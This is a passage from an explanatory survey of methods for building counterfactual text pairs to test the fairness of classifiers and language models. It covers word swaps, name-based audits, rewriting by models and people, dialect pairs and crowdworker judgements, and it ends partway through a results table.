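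Dixon and colleagues counted how often the listed words appeared in real comments but didn't swap them in those comments. To test their classifiers, they wrote sentence templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", and filled the gaps to make 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Two sentences that differ only in the word filling the gap form a pair. Templates avoid most broken sentences because the writer controls everything around the gap, but few real comments look like them, so a classifier may behave differently on real ones.

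Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, built a much longer list called HolisticBias. It has 594 descriptors on 13 axes, such as ability, nationality and socioeconomic class. The team started with its own suggestions, then added synonyms, antonyms and words that occur in similar contexts. More than two dozen people, including members of several of the communities described, commented on the list and contributed terms. Meta, where the team worked, says the list contains terms that people use for themselves, rather than just common dictionary terms. Combining the descriptors with nouns and 26 templates gives about 460,000 sentences.

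A longer list can expose differences on subjects that a short one barely covers. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) names neurodiversity, socioeconomic class and language background as areas that HolisticBias makes it possible to study. Smith and colleagues took their title from one such case. When a user introduced himself as an autistic dad, the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 said it was sorry to hear that and asked about hobbies that helped him cope. The list of 50 has no word for autism, so swapping its words would not have revealed this response.

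Results can also depend on which word is used for a group. Smith and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns lower probability to the words in a text. In sentences that begin "I love", "able-bodied" was among the ability terms with the lowest perplexity for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, while "non-disabled" was among those with the highest, even though the two words mean nearly the same thing. Someone who tested only one of them could wrongly attribute the result to the group rather than the word.

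Smith and colleagues count any difference between descriptors as bias and leave each user to decide which differences are harmful. That suits a measuring tool, but it means the list alone does not specify which inputs a model should treat alike. Garg and colleagues' rule would cover 176,121 pairs if applied to all 594 terms, compared with 1,225 for the list of 50, and someone would still have to decide which of those swaps deserve equal treatment.

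A word list can also assign a term to the wrong group. Dorner and colleagues took about 110 words for 15 groups from HolisticBias, and their list for Latinos includes "Filipino-American". A swap meant to turn a comment about white people into one about Latinos could therefore produce one about Filipino Americans, whom most readers would call Asian.

### How swaps go wrong

Many identity words have other meanings. Dorner and colleagues found that word replacement turned "white house" into "black house", which produces a pair about buildings that can't be used to test how a model treats people. Word replacement could also turn "drive straight home" into "drive gay home", or "Christian Bale" into "Muslim Bale". A list of phrases to skip, such as "white wine" and "black market", prevents the most common mistakes, but someone has to think of each phrase in advance.

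Swaps can also make a true statement false. In another of Dorner and colleagues' pairs, the altered comment calls Barack Obama white. Raters saw no difference in factual accuracy in 73% of their answers about replacement pairs, the lowest figure for the three methods in the study. The harm depends on the task. A toxicity filter might reasonably give both comments about Obama the same score, though some readers would take the false one as sarcasm. But a misinformation filter should not treat them alike.

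Texts that mention several groups cause a different problem. Suppose a comment says that Muslim students invited Christian students to dinner. Changing only "Muslim" to "Christian" makes both groups Christian and removes the contrast. Garg and colleagues' two-way swap keeps the contrast but reverses who invited whom. The reversal matters little in this example, but if "a white officer stopped a Black driver" becomes "a Black officer stopped a white driver" and the score changes, nobody can tell whether the officer's race or the driver's caused the change.

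A text may also refer to one group in several ways. Replacing "Muslim" with "Jewish" in "Muslim parents say Islam teaches patience" leaves "Islam" unchanged. Garg and colleagues list multiple references to a group among the problems they had not yet solved.

Some differences between groups involve more than one word, as in "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Swapping only the group name gives "Jews go to church", which is odd, and a classifier's score may change because of the oddness. Also swapping "church" with "temple" would fix this sentence but damage others, such as one about a Buddhist temple.

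The last failure, and the easiest to overlook, occurs when a text contains no listed word. Φ_A(x) is then empty, and the definition does not constrain how the classifier scores that text. "Hindu" is not among the 50 words, so a classifier could score "Some people are Hindu" at 0.98 and still satisfy Garg and colleagues' definition, even with a tolerance of 0. Plurals can be missed in the same way, because a program that matches whole words finds "Muslim" but not "Muslims" unless the list has both.

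### Pronouns in biographies

Biographies show gender mostly through pronouns, and an employer's software should usually ignore gender. Dorner and colleagues cite a 2019 study by De-Arteaga and others that found that explicit indicators of gender significantly affect classifiers that predict a person's occupation from a biography. To test for this, a program can change "she" to "he" and check whether the predicted occupation changes.

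A program that swaps gendered pronouns in English has to work out the grammatical role of each "her", because "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him". For example, the correct counterpart of the biography "She is a surgeon, and her patients trust her" is "He is a surgeon, and his patients trust him". In the other direction, "his" can become "her" or "hers".

When one gendered word is replaced, every other sign of gender in the text has to change too. Dorner and colleagues' word lists for men and women contain nouns such as "mother" and "husband" but no pronouns, so a replacement could turn "She is a mother" into "She is a husband". A biography might also indicate gender by mentioning a women's college or a first name.

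When a text mentions a spouse, testers must decide whether to swap the spouse's gender too. If a surgeon "lives with her husband", swapping only the words for the surgeon gives "lives with his husband", which also changes the surgeon's apparent sexual orientation. Swapping both gives "lives with his wife", which keeps the orientation but changes a second person's gender. The second version is usually closer to what testers want.

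### Names as signals of race

Job applications rarely state an applicant's race, but employers may infer it from the name. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) varied the names on invented résumés to test employers in Boston and Chicago. They sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, usually four per advertisement, and randomly gave half of the résumés white-sounding names and half African American-sounding names. Employers responded to 9.65% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African American-sounding names, a ratio of 1.5.

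To choose the names, they first used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names that were much more frequent in one racial group than in the other. Then, in public places in Chicago, they asked 30 people per name what race they associated with it. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African American in the birth records but which many people did not perceive that way.

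Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, connect this experiment to individual fairness. They write h(x) for the employer's decision on résumé x, and T(x) for the same résumé with a name from the other group. The quantity of interest is then

P{h(X) ≠ h(T(X))},

the probability that changing the name changes the decision. This is not quite what Bertrand and Mullainathan measured, because no employer received the same résumé under two names. They compared average callback rates, where changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that replacing African American names with white ones gained 50 callbacks per 1,000 résumés and lost 18. The rates would differ by 3.2 percentage points, as they did in the experiment, but the name would have changed the decision for 6.8% of résumés. Someone testing a classifier can run every résumé under both names and count the changes directly.

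### What else a name carries

An employer who reads the name "Lakisha" may infer the applicant's social class as well as her race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by looking at the education of mothers who gave their children the names in the experiment. The white names came from somewhat more educated families. Among white girls with those names, 91.7% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 83.9% of all white girls. But within each group of names, those with more educated mothers tended to get slightly fewer callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that class explained little of the callback gap.

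Later research weakens that conclusion. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, object that birth records show the real background of people with a given name, while employers act on the background they perceive. In five surveys with 11,530 respondents, they found that Americans tend to associate Black and Hispanic names with less education, lower income and lower social class. Even when the fifth survey stated the person's degree, respondents placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names, although the gap was much smaller for graduates of Ivy League universities. Stating the same education on two résumés therefore doesn't remove the class signal.

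Their results also suggest why the earlier check might have missed an effect. In three of the surveys, only seven of 40 first names differed significantly from their group's average for perceived education. If employers also assume similar backgrounds for most Black names, comparing callbacks among those names will not detect a penalty for class. The evidence is mixed, however, because another of the surveys, which used more names, found a wide range of perceived class within each group.

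Choosing names more carefully helps separate race from class, but only partly. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, used New York birth records to find names that match on race but differ on class. About 92% of boys named DaQuan have Black mothers, as do about 92% of boys named Jabari, but 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'. In a survey that 7,881 people completed, names more common among highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen and Nia, were less likely to be perceived as Black than names more common among less educated Black mothers, such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Removing the class signal thus also weakens the racial signal, as expected if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that such associations are part of what a racial category means.

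A name that signals race only weakly makes discrimination look smaller than it is. If an employer's callback rate is 5 percentage points lower for applicants it believes to be Black, and it recognises a name as Black 60% of the time, the measured gap will be only 3 points. Gaddis found that 37.5% of earlier name-based audits reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a list that Levitt and Dubner published in 2005, and that only 17.5% tested how people perceived the names they used.

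Names also go in and out of fashion, so they suggest an age. Bertrand and Mullainathan used names given to babies born between 1974 and 1979, who would have been in their twenties when the résumés went out. A tester who compares a name from that period with one popular among today's children changes the applicant's apparent age as well as their race. Names can suggest a religion too. Hakim and Rasheed, two of the names in the experiment, are Arabic in origin, and some employers may have assumed those applicants were Muslim.

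A language model may also produce a different output for a name simply because the name is rare in its training text. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for a similar effect in employers and found no systematic preference for more common names. Smith and colleagues added invented words to their descriptors, and GPT-2's perplexity was much higher for these than for real descriptors. Invented names could serve as a similar check. If a model treats an invented name and a rare Black name alike, unfamiliarity is a likely explanation.

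Using many names per group guards against several of these problems. If the outputs for two white names differ as much as the average outputs for white and Black names do, the tester has little reason to attribute the difference between the groups to race. Bertrand and Mullainathan had only about 200 résumés for each female name and 70 for each male name, so chance could explain much of the variation between their names. Running a language model on hundreds of names costs little.

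### Explicit labels compared with names

A tester can avoid this uncertainty by stating the attribute outright, as in "a Black woman". Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, which tested two older language models, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and opened each with a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", varying age, gender and nationality to make eight versions of each request. Neither model refused any request, but GPT-4 used significantly more cautious wording, such as "might" and "could", with younger men, and LLaMA's emotional tone varied more widely between groups. The team collected only one answer per version from each model, so any difference between two particular answers may be partly due to chance.

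Labels such as "immigrant" and "US-born" can make distinctions that names can't. A Korean surname suggests Korean ancestry, but it doesn't show whether the person was born in Seoul or Chicago. A label also applies to everyone in a group, while only some members have a distinctive name. Gaddis reports that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers gave more often than white mothers did.

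On the other hand, few people introduce themselves as a younger male immigrant professional when they ask for advice. Such a statement can lead a model to treat the attribute as relevant to the answer, and a model trained to avoid discrimination may discriminate less when the group is named than when it must be inferred. A model could therefore treat "a Black applicant" and "a white applicant" alike and still favour Emily over Lakisha. Bertrand and Mullainathan also considered signalling race through membership of a minority organisation, but rejected this because they felt it might convey even more besides race than a name does.

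The better cue to swap is usually the one that appears in the system's real inputs. Résumés carry names and seldom mention race, so a test of résumé-screening software should swap names. Comments about groups normally name the group, so a test of a comment filter should swap explicit labels. A chatbot may receive either kind of cue, and testing it with only one gives no evidence about how it responds to the other.

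## Making pairs by rewriting the text

In rewriting, a person or a language model rephrases a text for another group, changing whatever needs to change. A person can easily rewrite "Christians go to church" as "Jews go to temple", which swapping listed words can't do. A good rewriter keeps every reference to a person consistent, works out from the grammar whether "her" should become "his" or "him", and leaves "white house" alone. Rewriting can also change implicit signs of a group that nobody thought to list. Many methods favour altered texts with as few edits as possible, but *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) points out that this works badly for long texts, because removing every reference to a group often takes several edits.

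Rewriting gives a tester less control than swapping words. The tester knows exactly which words a swap changed, but someone has to compare the two texts to find what a rewrite changed, which is impractical for 100,000 pairs. The rewriter may also have dropped a clause, softened an insult or added a detail. If a classifier then gives the two texts different labels, it may be responding correctly to one of these unintended changes.

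### Style transfer

Dorner and colleagues used both replacement and rewriting to make pairs for toxicity classification. One of their rewriting methods adapts style transfer, which normally changes the manner of a text, for example from rude to polite, while keeping its content. They treat the group a comment mentions as its style. The method needs only labels for the groups each comment mentions, not examples of rewritten comments. Human raters had already supplied these labels for part of Civil Comments, a public dataset of about 2 million online comments.

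The method uses two neural networks. The classifier gives a probability p(j|s) that sentence s mentions group j, and a generator fills gaps in sentences. To train the generator, a program blanked out the words in each comment that had above-average attention weights in the classifier, a rough sign of which words the classifier relied on. The program then put the name of a group the comment mentioned in front of the remaining text. The generator learned to restore the original comment, and so learned what commenters tend to write when they mention each group.

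To rewrite a comment about group j so that it is about group j', the program takes these steps:

1. Mask the word whose removal most reduces p(j|s).
2. Keep masking words in this way until the probability falls below 0.25.
3. Put the name of group j' in front of the remaining text and have the generator fill the gaps, keeping the five most promising versions as it writes.
4. Choose the version s' with the largest value of p(j'|s') − p(j|s').

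Suppose the comment is "Christians go to church on Sunday" and the classifier is 99% confident that it mentions Christians. Masking "Christians" might lower this only to 60%, because "church" is still there. Masking "church" as well might lower it to 10%, which is below the threshold, so the masking stops. The generator then completes "___ go to ___ on Sunday" for Jews, and might write "Jews go to temple on Sunday". "Sunday" also suggests Christianity, but it stays because the masking stopped before reaching it. A lower threshold might remove it, but might also remove content that has nothing to do with religion.

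The generator is trained on the same kind of comments that the toxicity classifier will score, so it can pick up terms that a list of polite identity words would miss. It can also replace a group with one from a different category, for example by turning a comment about transgender people into one about Catholics.

### Rewriting with GPT-3

Dorner and colleagues also used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020, in three ways:

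- They asked it to rewrite a comment to be about one group rather than another.
- They gave a similar instruction to its edit mode, which revised a text that the user supplied.
- They replaced the group words with a program, then told the edit mode to "Fix grammatical errors and logical inconsistencies".

The team also used the group classifier to discard failed rewrites, as it had with word replacements, but this check can't detect whether a rewrite kept the rest of the comment. GPT-3's edit mode reduced a long insult aimed at a Hindu nationalist to "A White person." This would pass the check because it mentions the target group and not the original one. Style transfer uses the same classifier to choose what to mask, which version to use and whether to keep the pair, so nothing else in the process corrects the classifier's mistakes.

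The final pool contains 100,000 candidate pairs:

| Method | Pairs generated | Pairs in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 980,667 | 42,500 |
| Style transfer | 681,111 | 42,500 |
| GPT-3, asked to rewrite | 6,322 | 6,200 |
| GPT-3, edit mode | 3,704 | 3,500 |
| GPT-3, repairing a word replacement | 5,330 | 5,300 |

Almost half the pool therefore began as word replacements. The team's resources limited how much text GPT-3 could supply, and GPT-3 was worse at some changes than others. It so rarely succeeded in swapping references to gay and straight people that Dorner and colleagues left that swap out of one of their studies with human raters.

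Their appendix shows how different methods rewrote the same comment. Style transfer turned "I agree with those many trans-gendered" into a comment about "pre-gospel Catholics", and GPT-3 turned it into one about "many Christians". Another commenter wrote, "I'm an atheist and I don't care about obnoxious atheists." GPT-3's edit mode replaced "atheist" with "Hindu" throughout, so the writer still belongs to the group. When simply asked to rewrite the comment, GPT-3 returned "I don't care about obnoxious Hindus," which drops the writer's membership and makes the remark look like an outsider's insult. A moderator could reasonably treat this version differently from the original.

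To test whether rewriting had added variety, Dorner and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish word-replacement pairs from the rest. It was right more than 91.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rewritten pairs clearly differ from the word-replacement pairs, but some of the difference may come from rewriting errors. Several of GPT-3's rewrites begin with a stray full stop or omit the opening sentence. Raters still thought that, for every method, the two texts in most pairs should be treated alike.

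### Rewrites by people

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, paid people to do the rewriting. Their dataset, PANDA, contains 98,583 pairs, about as many as in Dorner and colleagues' pool. It took 524 crowdworkers five months. One worker marked the words in a passage that revealed someone's gender, race or age. Another recorded which group each word indicated. A third rewrote the passage so that the person belonged to a different group, changing every reference to that person but as little else as possible.

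This produces changes that would be hard to write as rules. A passage about Queen Victoria's marriage became one about King Victor, with every pronoun changed but "mother" kept. The instructions also told workers not to change references to other people, so "she saw her husband" should become "he saw his husband".

The dataset only changes people within one category at a time, so a reference to a woman can become one to a man or a non-binary person, but not to a Muslim. Dorner and colleagues suggest this is probably because human rewriting is expensive, and they count changes across categories as an advantage of their own methods. Such changes cover more pairs, but they can alter a text drastically. In one of their examples, GPT-3 turned a comment about keeping men out of women's toilets into one about keeping white people out of black toilets, so a remark about a current dispute became a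 reference to racial segregation.

Human rewriters make mistakes too. Four experts audited 300 of PANDA's pairs, two to each pair, and Qian and colleagues counted a problem if either expert reported it:

- 44.7% changed a fact about the world, as the invention of King Victor does.
- 25.7% were incomplete or incorrect, usually because the worker had missed a pronoun in a long passage.
- 18.0% contained typing errors or unnatural wording, such as "her young adult parents" for "her parents".

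Because rewriting can change facts, Qian and colleagues warn against using their method on data for detecting misinformation. They also removed 43 potentially harmful pairs, including some that changed "white supremacy" to "cherokee supremacy", the same problem as with "black power" and "white power". People had written the pairs, but their task was to change the group, not to judge whether both versions deserved equal treatment.

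Qian and colleagues also used the rewrites to train a language model to rewrite text, and compared it with two rule-based programs. On average, the model's output was 5.2 word edits away from a human rewrite, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for the programs. One program produced "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek", and the other left the original sentence unchanged.

Even a fluent rewrite can change the right answer for a task. Suppose a classifier must decide whether "John saw his aunt" implies "John saw his uncle". It doesn't, but if a rewriter changes "aunt" to "uncle" in the first sentence, the two sentences become identical and the answer becomes yes. An expert checked 125 automatic rewrites from five language tasks and agreed with the original label for 116 of them. Most disagreements came from errors or explicit content in the source data.

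### Changing the author's dialect

Dialect pairs keep a text's content but change who appears to have written it, whereas the rewrites above change whom the text is about. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, with Standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in African American English and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in Standard American English. Neither version mentions a group, so swapping identity words could not produce this pair.

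The team used an existing set of 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standard American English. They inserted each text into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that a model gave to words like "intelligent" and "lazy". They also used 2,000 tweets in the two dialects that were not translations of each other.

Translations isolate the effect of grammar and vocabulary. But people who use different dialects also tend to write about different topics, and a model may react to those too. Hofmann and colleagues therefore argue that testing only translations could underestimate the harm to real speakers. Unmatched tweets capture the effect of topic as well, but they don't give a tester pairs that deserve equal treatment, since two different messages may warrant different responses.

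Both comparisons gave similar results, and the main figures combine them. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, the models favoured conviction for 68.7% of texts in African American English and 62.1% of texts in Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they favoured the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the Standard American English texts. These rates come from 12 older models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

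When asked about African Americans by name, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with words such as "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". For speakers of the dialect, the strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". A tester whose pairs only swapped "Black" and "white" would have missed this prejudice.

The two texts in a dialect pair also differ in how closely they follow standard spelling and grammar, and a model might respond negatively to any departure from them. Hofmann and colleagues tested this explanation, as well as a negative response to dialects in general, and found that neither adequately explained the results. Translating between dialects can also change the meaning of a text. In African American English, "she be late" means that she is usually late, so "she is late" would be a wrong translation. Even when a translation is faithful,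 whether a model should treat the two texts alike depends on the task, as with other pairs. A comment filter should, but a program that teaches Standard English has to respond to the difference.

### Pairs written by newer models

A language model can also write both members of a pair. In *SCOPE*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to produce 120,640 pairs of prompts for testing chatbots. They started with 1,508 sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs, an older dataset about stereotypes. The model reduced each sentence pair to a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity (the topic) and gay men and straight men (the groups). From each topic and its two groups, it wrote 20 pairs of prompts for each of four purposes: question, recommendation, direction and clarification.

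Two of the researchers checked all 1,508 triples by hand in five one-hour sessions, or about 12 seconds per triple. They corrected some, for example by replacing a vague topic with "driving under the influence". But the team reports no human check of the 120,640 pairs that the model then wrote. Some pairs from early attempts weren't counterfactual, so the team gave the model step-by-step instructions and examples. They don't report how many faulty pairs remained. They describe every pair as validated, but the checks they report don't fully support that.

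Even a clean pair in SCOPE may not warrant equal treatment. One pair asks how ease of employment affects men and how it affects women. The prompts differ by one word, but a good answer about women might discuss maternity leave or occupations that have excluded them. SCOPE's records list the topic, the groups and the purpose, but not whether the answers should match, so someone would have to sort the pairs before using them as a constraint set.

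In earlier work, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) built a testing framework around prompts of this kind. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that the framework improved the detection of fairness violations by up to 60% over an older method. They intend it to assist a human tester, not replace one, which matters when interpreting the improvement because a faulty pair can also produce different answers and look like a violation.

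Other projects have automated the checking. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) keeps the group named in a sentence and changes what the sentence attributes to it, for example from "chatter constantly" to "are quiet and reserved". Two language models write the alternatives. A grammar checker removes broken sentences, and another model estimates the probability that the old and new sentences contradict each other. A pair is kept only if that probability exceeds 0.8 in both directions. This works because "opposite in meaning" is a fairly clear standard. A contradiction test can't establish that two sentences deserve the same treatment, because that is a moral judgement.

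Models can also add an identity to a text that mentions none, which a word-replacement program can't do. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests software that grades call-centre workers from transcripts of their calls. The test changes signs of identity already in a transcript and inserts new details that imply one. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) has a model insert attributes with minimal edits, then uses a separate prompt to reject texts that are logically or physically impossible, such as those that combine a gender and family role that can't occur together. An inserted detail can still be conspicuous. If a transcript mentions a worker's religion for no apparent reason, a model may respond to the oddness of the mention as well as to the religion.

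### Changing only the attribute, or also what follows from it

Suppose a biography describes a surgeon who rows for a women's club and took a year off after giving birth. To make the surgeon a man, a rewriter has to change the pronouns and probably the club. "Giving birth" might become "the birth of his child". The rewriter also has to decide whether to remove the year off, since fewer fathers take one. Each further change makes the biography more typical of a man, but depends more on the rewriter's beliefs about how men live.

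Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) compared the two approaches in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, using tables of data rather than text. One dataset describes children who may have a urinary tract infection, and the other, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants who may reoffend. The researchers built two sets of pairs for each dataset. In the flip pairs, only the person's recorded race changed. In the other set, a language model also changed any features it classified as affected by race, such as a defendant's number of prior offences.

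To check the model's changes, the team used an algorithm to estimate from the data which features influence others. The changes broke this estimated structure in 32% of the infection pairs and 23% of the COMPAS pairs, which the team discarded. Some of the discarded pairs may have been sound, because the algorithm assumes that relationships are linear and that no unrecorded factor influences more than one feature. Anderson and colleagues therefore treat the check as a practical proxy.

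They then used activation steering with each set of pairs to reduce the effect of race on a model's predictions. Activation steering adds a vector to the network's internal values while it runs, and they calculated this vector from how those values differed within the pairs. Each set of pairs from each dataset gave one vector, and they tested every vector on both datasets. They measured the average change in predicted probability between the members of a pair, which would be 0 if race had no effect.

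| Pairs used | Effect on the average change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Fell by 0.089 to 0.154 in three tests, rose by 0.165 in one | Fell by 4.3 and 5.5 percentage points in two tests, no significant change in the others |
| Model-written | Fell by 0.018 to 0.088 in all four tests | Fell by 2.0 percentage points in one test, no significant change in the others |

Anderson and colleagues suggest that flipping race alone can create unrealistic records. Part of the vector would then reflect how unusual the records are, and removing that part could reduce accuracy. This is plausible, but the two sets also differed in size and filtering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edits. It also leaves open whether the same pattern would hold for text.

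The two kinds of pair also set different fairness requirements. If a word swap like Garg and colleagues' changes only a defendant's race, equal treatment means ignoring race as such. If a rewriter also changes the number of prior offences, as Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness requires, equal treatment means giving the same score to two different criminal records. Some people would defend this as a correction for unequal policing, while others would object that it ignores relevant evidence.

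Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies here too, because deciding what follows from a category requires an account of what the category is. Anderson and colleagues left that decision to a small language model, instructing it to also change features with a plausible causal connection to the category and to avoid stereotypical effects. These instructions can conflict, because the belief that race affects a defendant's record may be an accurate account of policing or a stereotype about crime. A reader who sees only a changed number in a table can't tell which one produced it.

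### Stereotypes from the generator

Any model that fills a gap in a text with a reference to a particular group has to draw on what it has learned about that group. In one of Dorner and colleagues' examples, a commenter objects to calling the United States a "Christian nation", and style transfer changes the phrase to "white racist nation". Nothing in the original corresponds to "racist", and the word makes the comment more likely to be toxic whatever the reader thinks of white people. Including this pair in a constraint set requires a classifier to ignore an accusation of racism.

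The selection rule may make such additions more likely. It favours the version in which the classifier detects the target group most strongly, and a phrase that commenters often use about a group can help the classifier identify that group even when the phrase is a stereotype. The rule does not penalise changes in tone.

Examples in a prompt can also introduce faults. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) gives a model several sample pairs to imitate. One changes "kinda girl" to "kinda masculine person", replacing an everyday word with a stilted phrase. Another changes "heterosexual" to "straight", which means the same orientation, so the group doesn't change.

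None of the figures above measures how often a generator adds a stereotype. The 32% and 23% in the steering study count violations of an estimated causal structure, and PANDA's audit counts several kinds of error together. Dorner and colleagues print five randomly selected style-transfer pairs, and at least four change something other than the group. One adds "racist", and another turns a group from the alleged perpetrators of rape into its victims. Five pairs are far too few to estimate a rate, but they justify checking a larger sample.

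To measure this directly, researchers could have the generator rewrite each of a set of neutral comments for every group. Raters who can't see the original could then mark insults, changes of occupation and other additions. If "racist" appears more often in rewrites about white people, or "criminal" in rewrites about Black people, the generator has introduced an association that the source comments didn't contain. Having the generator also rewrite each comment for its original group would show how much it changes when the group stays the same.

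## Asking people which pairs deserve equal treatment

A program can produce 100,000 pairs, but someone still has to decide which a model should treat alike. Dorner and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They then trained a classifier to predict the answers for pairs that nobody had judged.

### The study

The main study used 720 pairs, 240 each from word replacement, style transfer and GPT-3's plain rewriting. For each method, 80 pairs swapped men and women, 80 Christians and Muslims, and 80 black and white people, with half the swaps in each direction. Nine workers judged every pair.

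Dorner and colleagues asked each worker whether, without further context, it would be unfair or acceptable for a content moderator to delete one of the two comments but not the other. The worker could choose from four answers:

1. It would be unfair, because both comments ought to get the same treatment, "no matter what".
2. A moderator who deletes comment A should also delete comment B, but not the other way around.
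3. A moderator who deletes comment B should also delete comment A, but not the other way around.
4. Deleting either comment and keeping the other would be acceptable.

Workers also guessed how the average American would answer. They judged whether one comment was more factually or grammatically correct than the other, whether the group had changed as intended, and whether the content was otherwise the same.

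Pilot runs had attracted bots and people who misunderstood the task, so the team added a qualification test. To pass, workers had to give the intended answer for nine of ten pairs that the researchers considered fairly obvious. The team had first tried these pairs on other workers, and kept a pair only if at least eight of ten gave the intended answer and nobody argued convincingly against it. Every batch of 11 pairs contained another obvious pair as an attention check, and workers had to explain one of their answers in writing. Workers earned $1.20 per batch, later $1.30, or $0.83 for a shorter version that asked only about the average American. According to a website that tracks workers' earnings, this came to $16.17 an hour on average, though the team thinks this is probably too high.

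Careful people with unusual views about fairness can also fail the test, so the results describe people who agree with the researchers about the clear cases.

### What happened to the one-way answers

The second and third answers are one-way judgements, which a symmetric similarity function can't represent. Dorner and colleagues don't state how they coded these answers, but they almost certainly coded them as φ = 1, the same as "either is acceptable", because their φ has only two values and their results count only the first answer as a vote for equal treatment. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, reused the four answers but merged the last three into one label, "Not Unfair", because too few people chose them to analyse each separately.

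Merging the workers' answers can permit the opposite of what they asked for. Suppose all nine workers say that a moderator who deletes "That's so straight" must also delete "That's so gay". Their verdict becomes φ = 1, and the pair drops out of the constraint set. A filter can then delete the harmless sentence and keep the insult without breaking any constraint, although this is the one outcome all nine rejected. The ordered pairs of Jung and colleagues would have kept the verdict.

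### What the workers answered

| Measure | Word replacement | Style transfer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers calling different treatment unfair | 85.9% | 85.2% | 83.2% |
| Pairs where the majority called it unfair | 97.5% | 96.2% | 93.7% |
| Answers saying the group changed as intended | 89.3% | 79.2% | 81.9% |
| Answers saying the content was otherwise the same | 88.1% | 79.2% | 78.4% |
| Answers finding neither comment more factual | 73.0% | 76.2% | 78.5% |

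Word replacement did best on content because the program leaves every other word unchanged. But replacing words without regard to context can make a true statement false, as in the comment about Barack Obama, so the method did worst on factual consistency. Dorner and colleagues suggest that these factual errors may explain why word replacement led by about nine points on content but by at most three on fairness.

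Another possible explanation is the wording of the question. If one harmless comment is about the weather and another is about football, deleting only one of them would be unfair, because neither deserves deletion. A worker can therefore call different treatment unfair without finding the comments similar. This would help explain why workers called different treatment unfair in 85.2% of their answers about style-transfer pairs, but found the content the same in only 79.2%. For pairs of harmless comments, the label φ = 0 adds little, because any accurate filter would keep both anyway.

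The majorities of over 90% also come from three familiar swaps. The full pool of candidate pairs includes swaps between categories, such as from women to Catholics, and workers were less willing to treat those pairs alike. For 500 pairs drawn at random from the pool, Dorner and colleagues asked five workers each what the average American would say. Only 70.9% of the answers favored equal treatment, and a majority favored it for 78.8% of the pairs. Asking about the average American probably didn't lower these figures, because in the main study workers' own opinions differed from their guesses about the average American by at most one percentage point for each method.

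### Training a classifier to predict the answers

Paying people to judge all 100,000 pairs would have cost too much. Dorner and colleagues instead trained a BERT classifier that reads both comments together and gives a probability p that they do not deserve equal treatment. They chose the training pairs by active learning, in which the classifier's own uncertainty determines what people label next:

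1. Train the classifier on a random batch of labelled pairs.
2. Calculate its uncertainty about each unlabelled pair, 1 − max(p, 1 − p). This is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and 0.02 when p = 0.98.
3. Ask one worker about each of the 1,000 most uncertain pairs.
4. Train on the new answers and return to step 2.

Six rounds produced 5,490 usable labels. In simulations with 30% of the labels flipped at random, choosing uncertain pairs raised balanced accuracy by four to five points compared with choosing pairs at random. Asking three people about each pair, which meant covering a third as many pairs, had no clear benefit. This supports collecting one answer per pair, but only if people's disagreements resemble random errors.

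The resulting classifier labelled too many pairs alike. To correct this, the team took the pairs that both the worker and the classifier had labelled alike, picked the 500 with the lowest classifier confidence, and asked two more workers about each. For 47% of these pairs, both new workers said "not alike", outvoting the first. Dorner and colleagues treat these pairs as mislabelled. The team chose pairs that looked doubtful, so the 47% is not an error rate for the whole dataset. A two-to-one vote also doesn't prove that the first worker made a mistake, because people may simply disagree about the pair.

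The team tested the retrained classifier on the 500 random pairs. By majority vote, 394 of these deserved equal treatment and 106 did not. The classifier rejects a pair when p exceeds the threshold, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 makes it reject pairs with much smaller values of p. The counts below are approximate because the published percentages are averages over ten training runs.

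| Rule | Alike pairs recognised (of 394) | Other pairs recognised (of 106) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "alike" | 394 | 0 | 78.8% | 50.0% |
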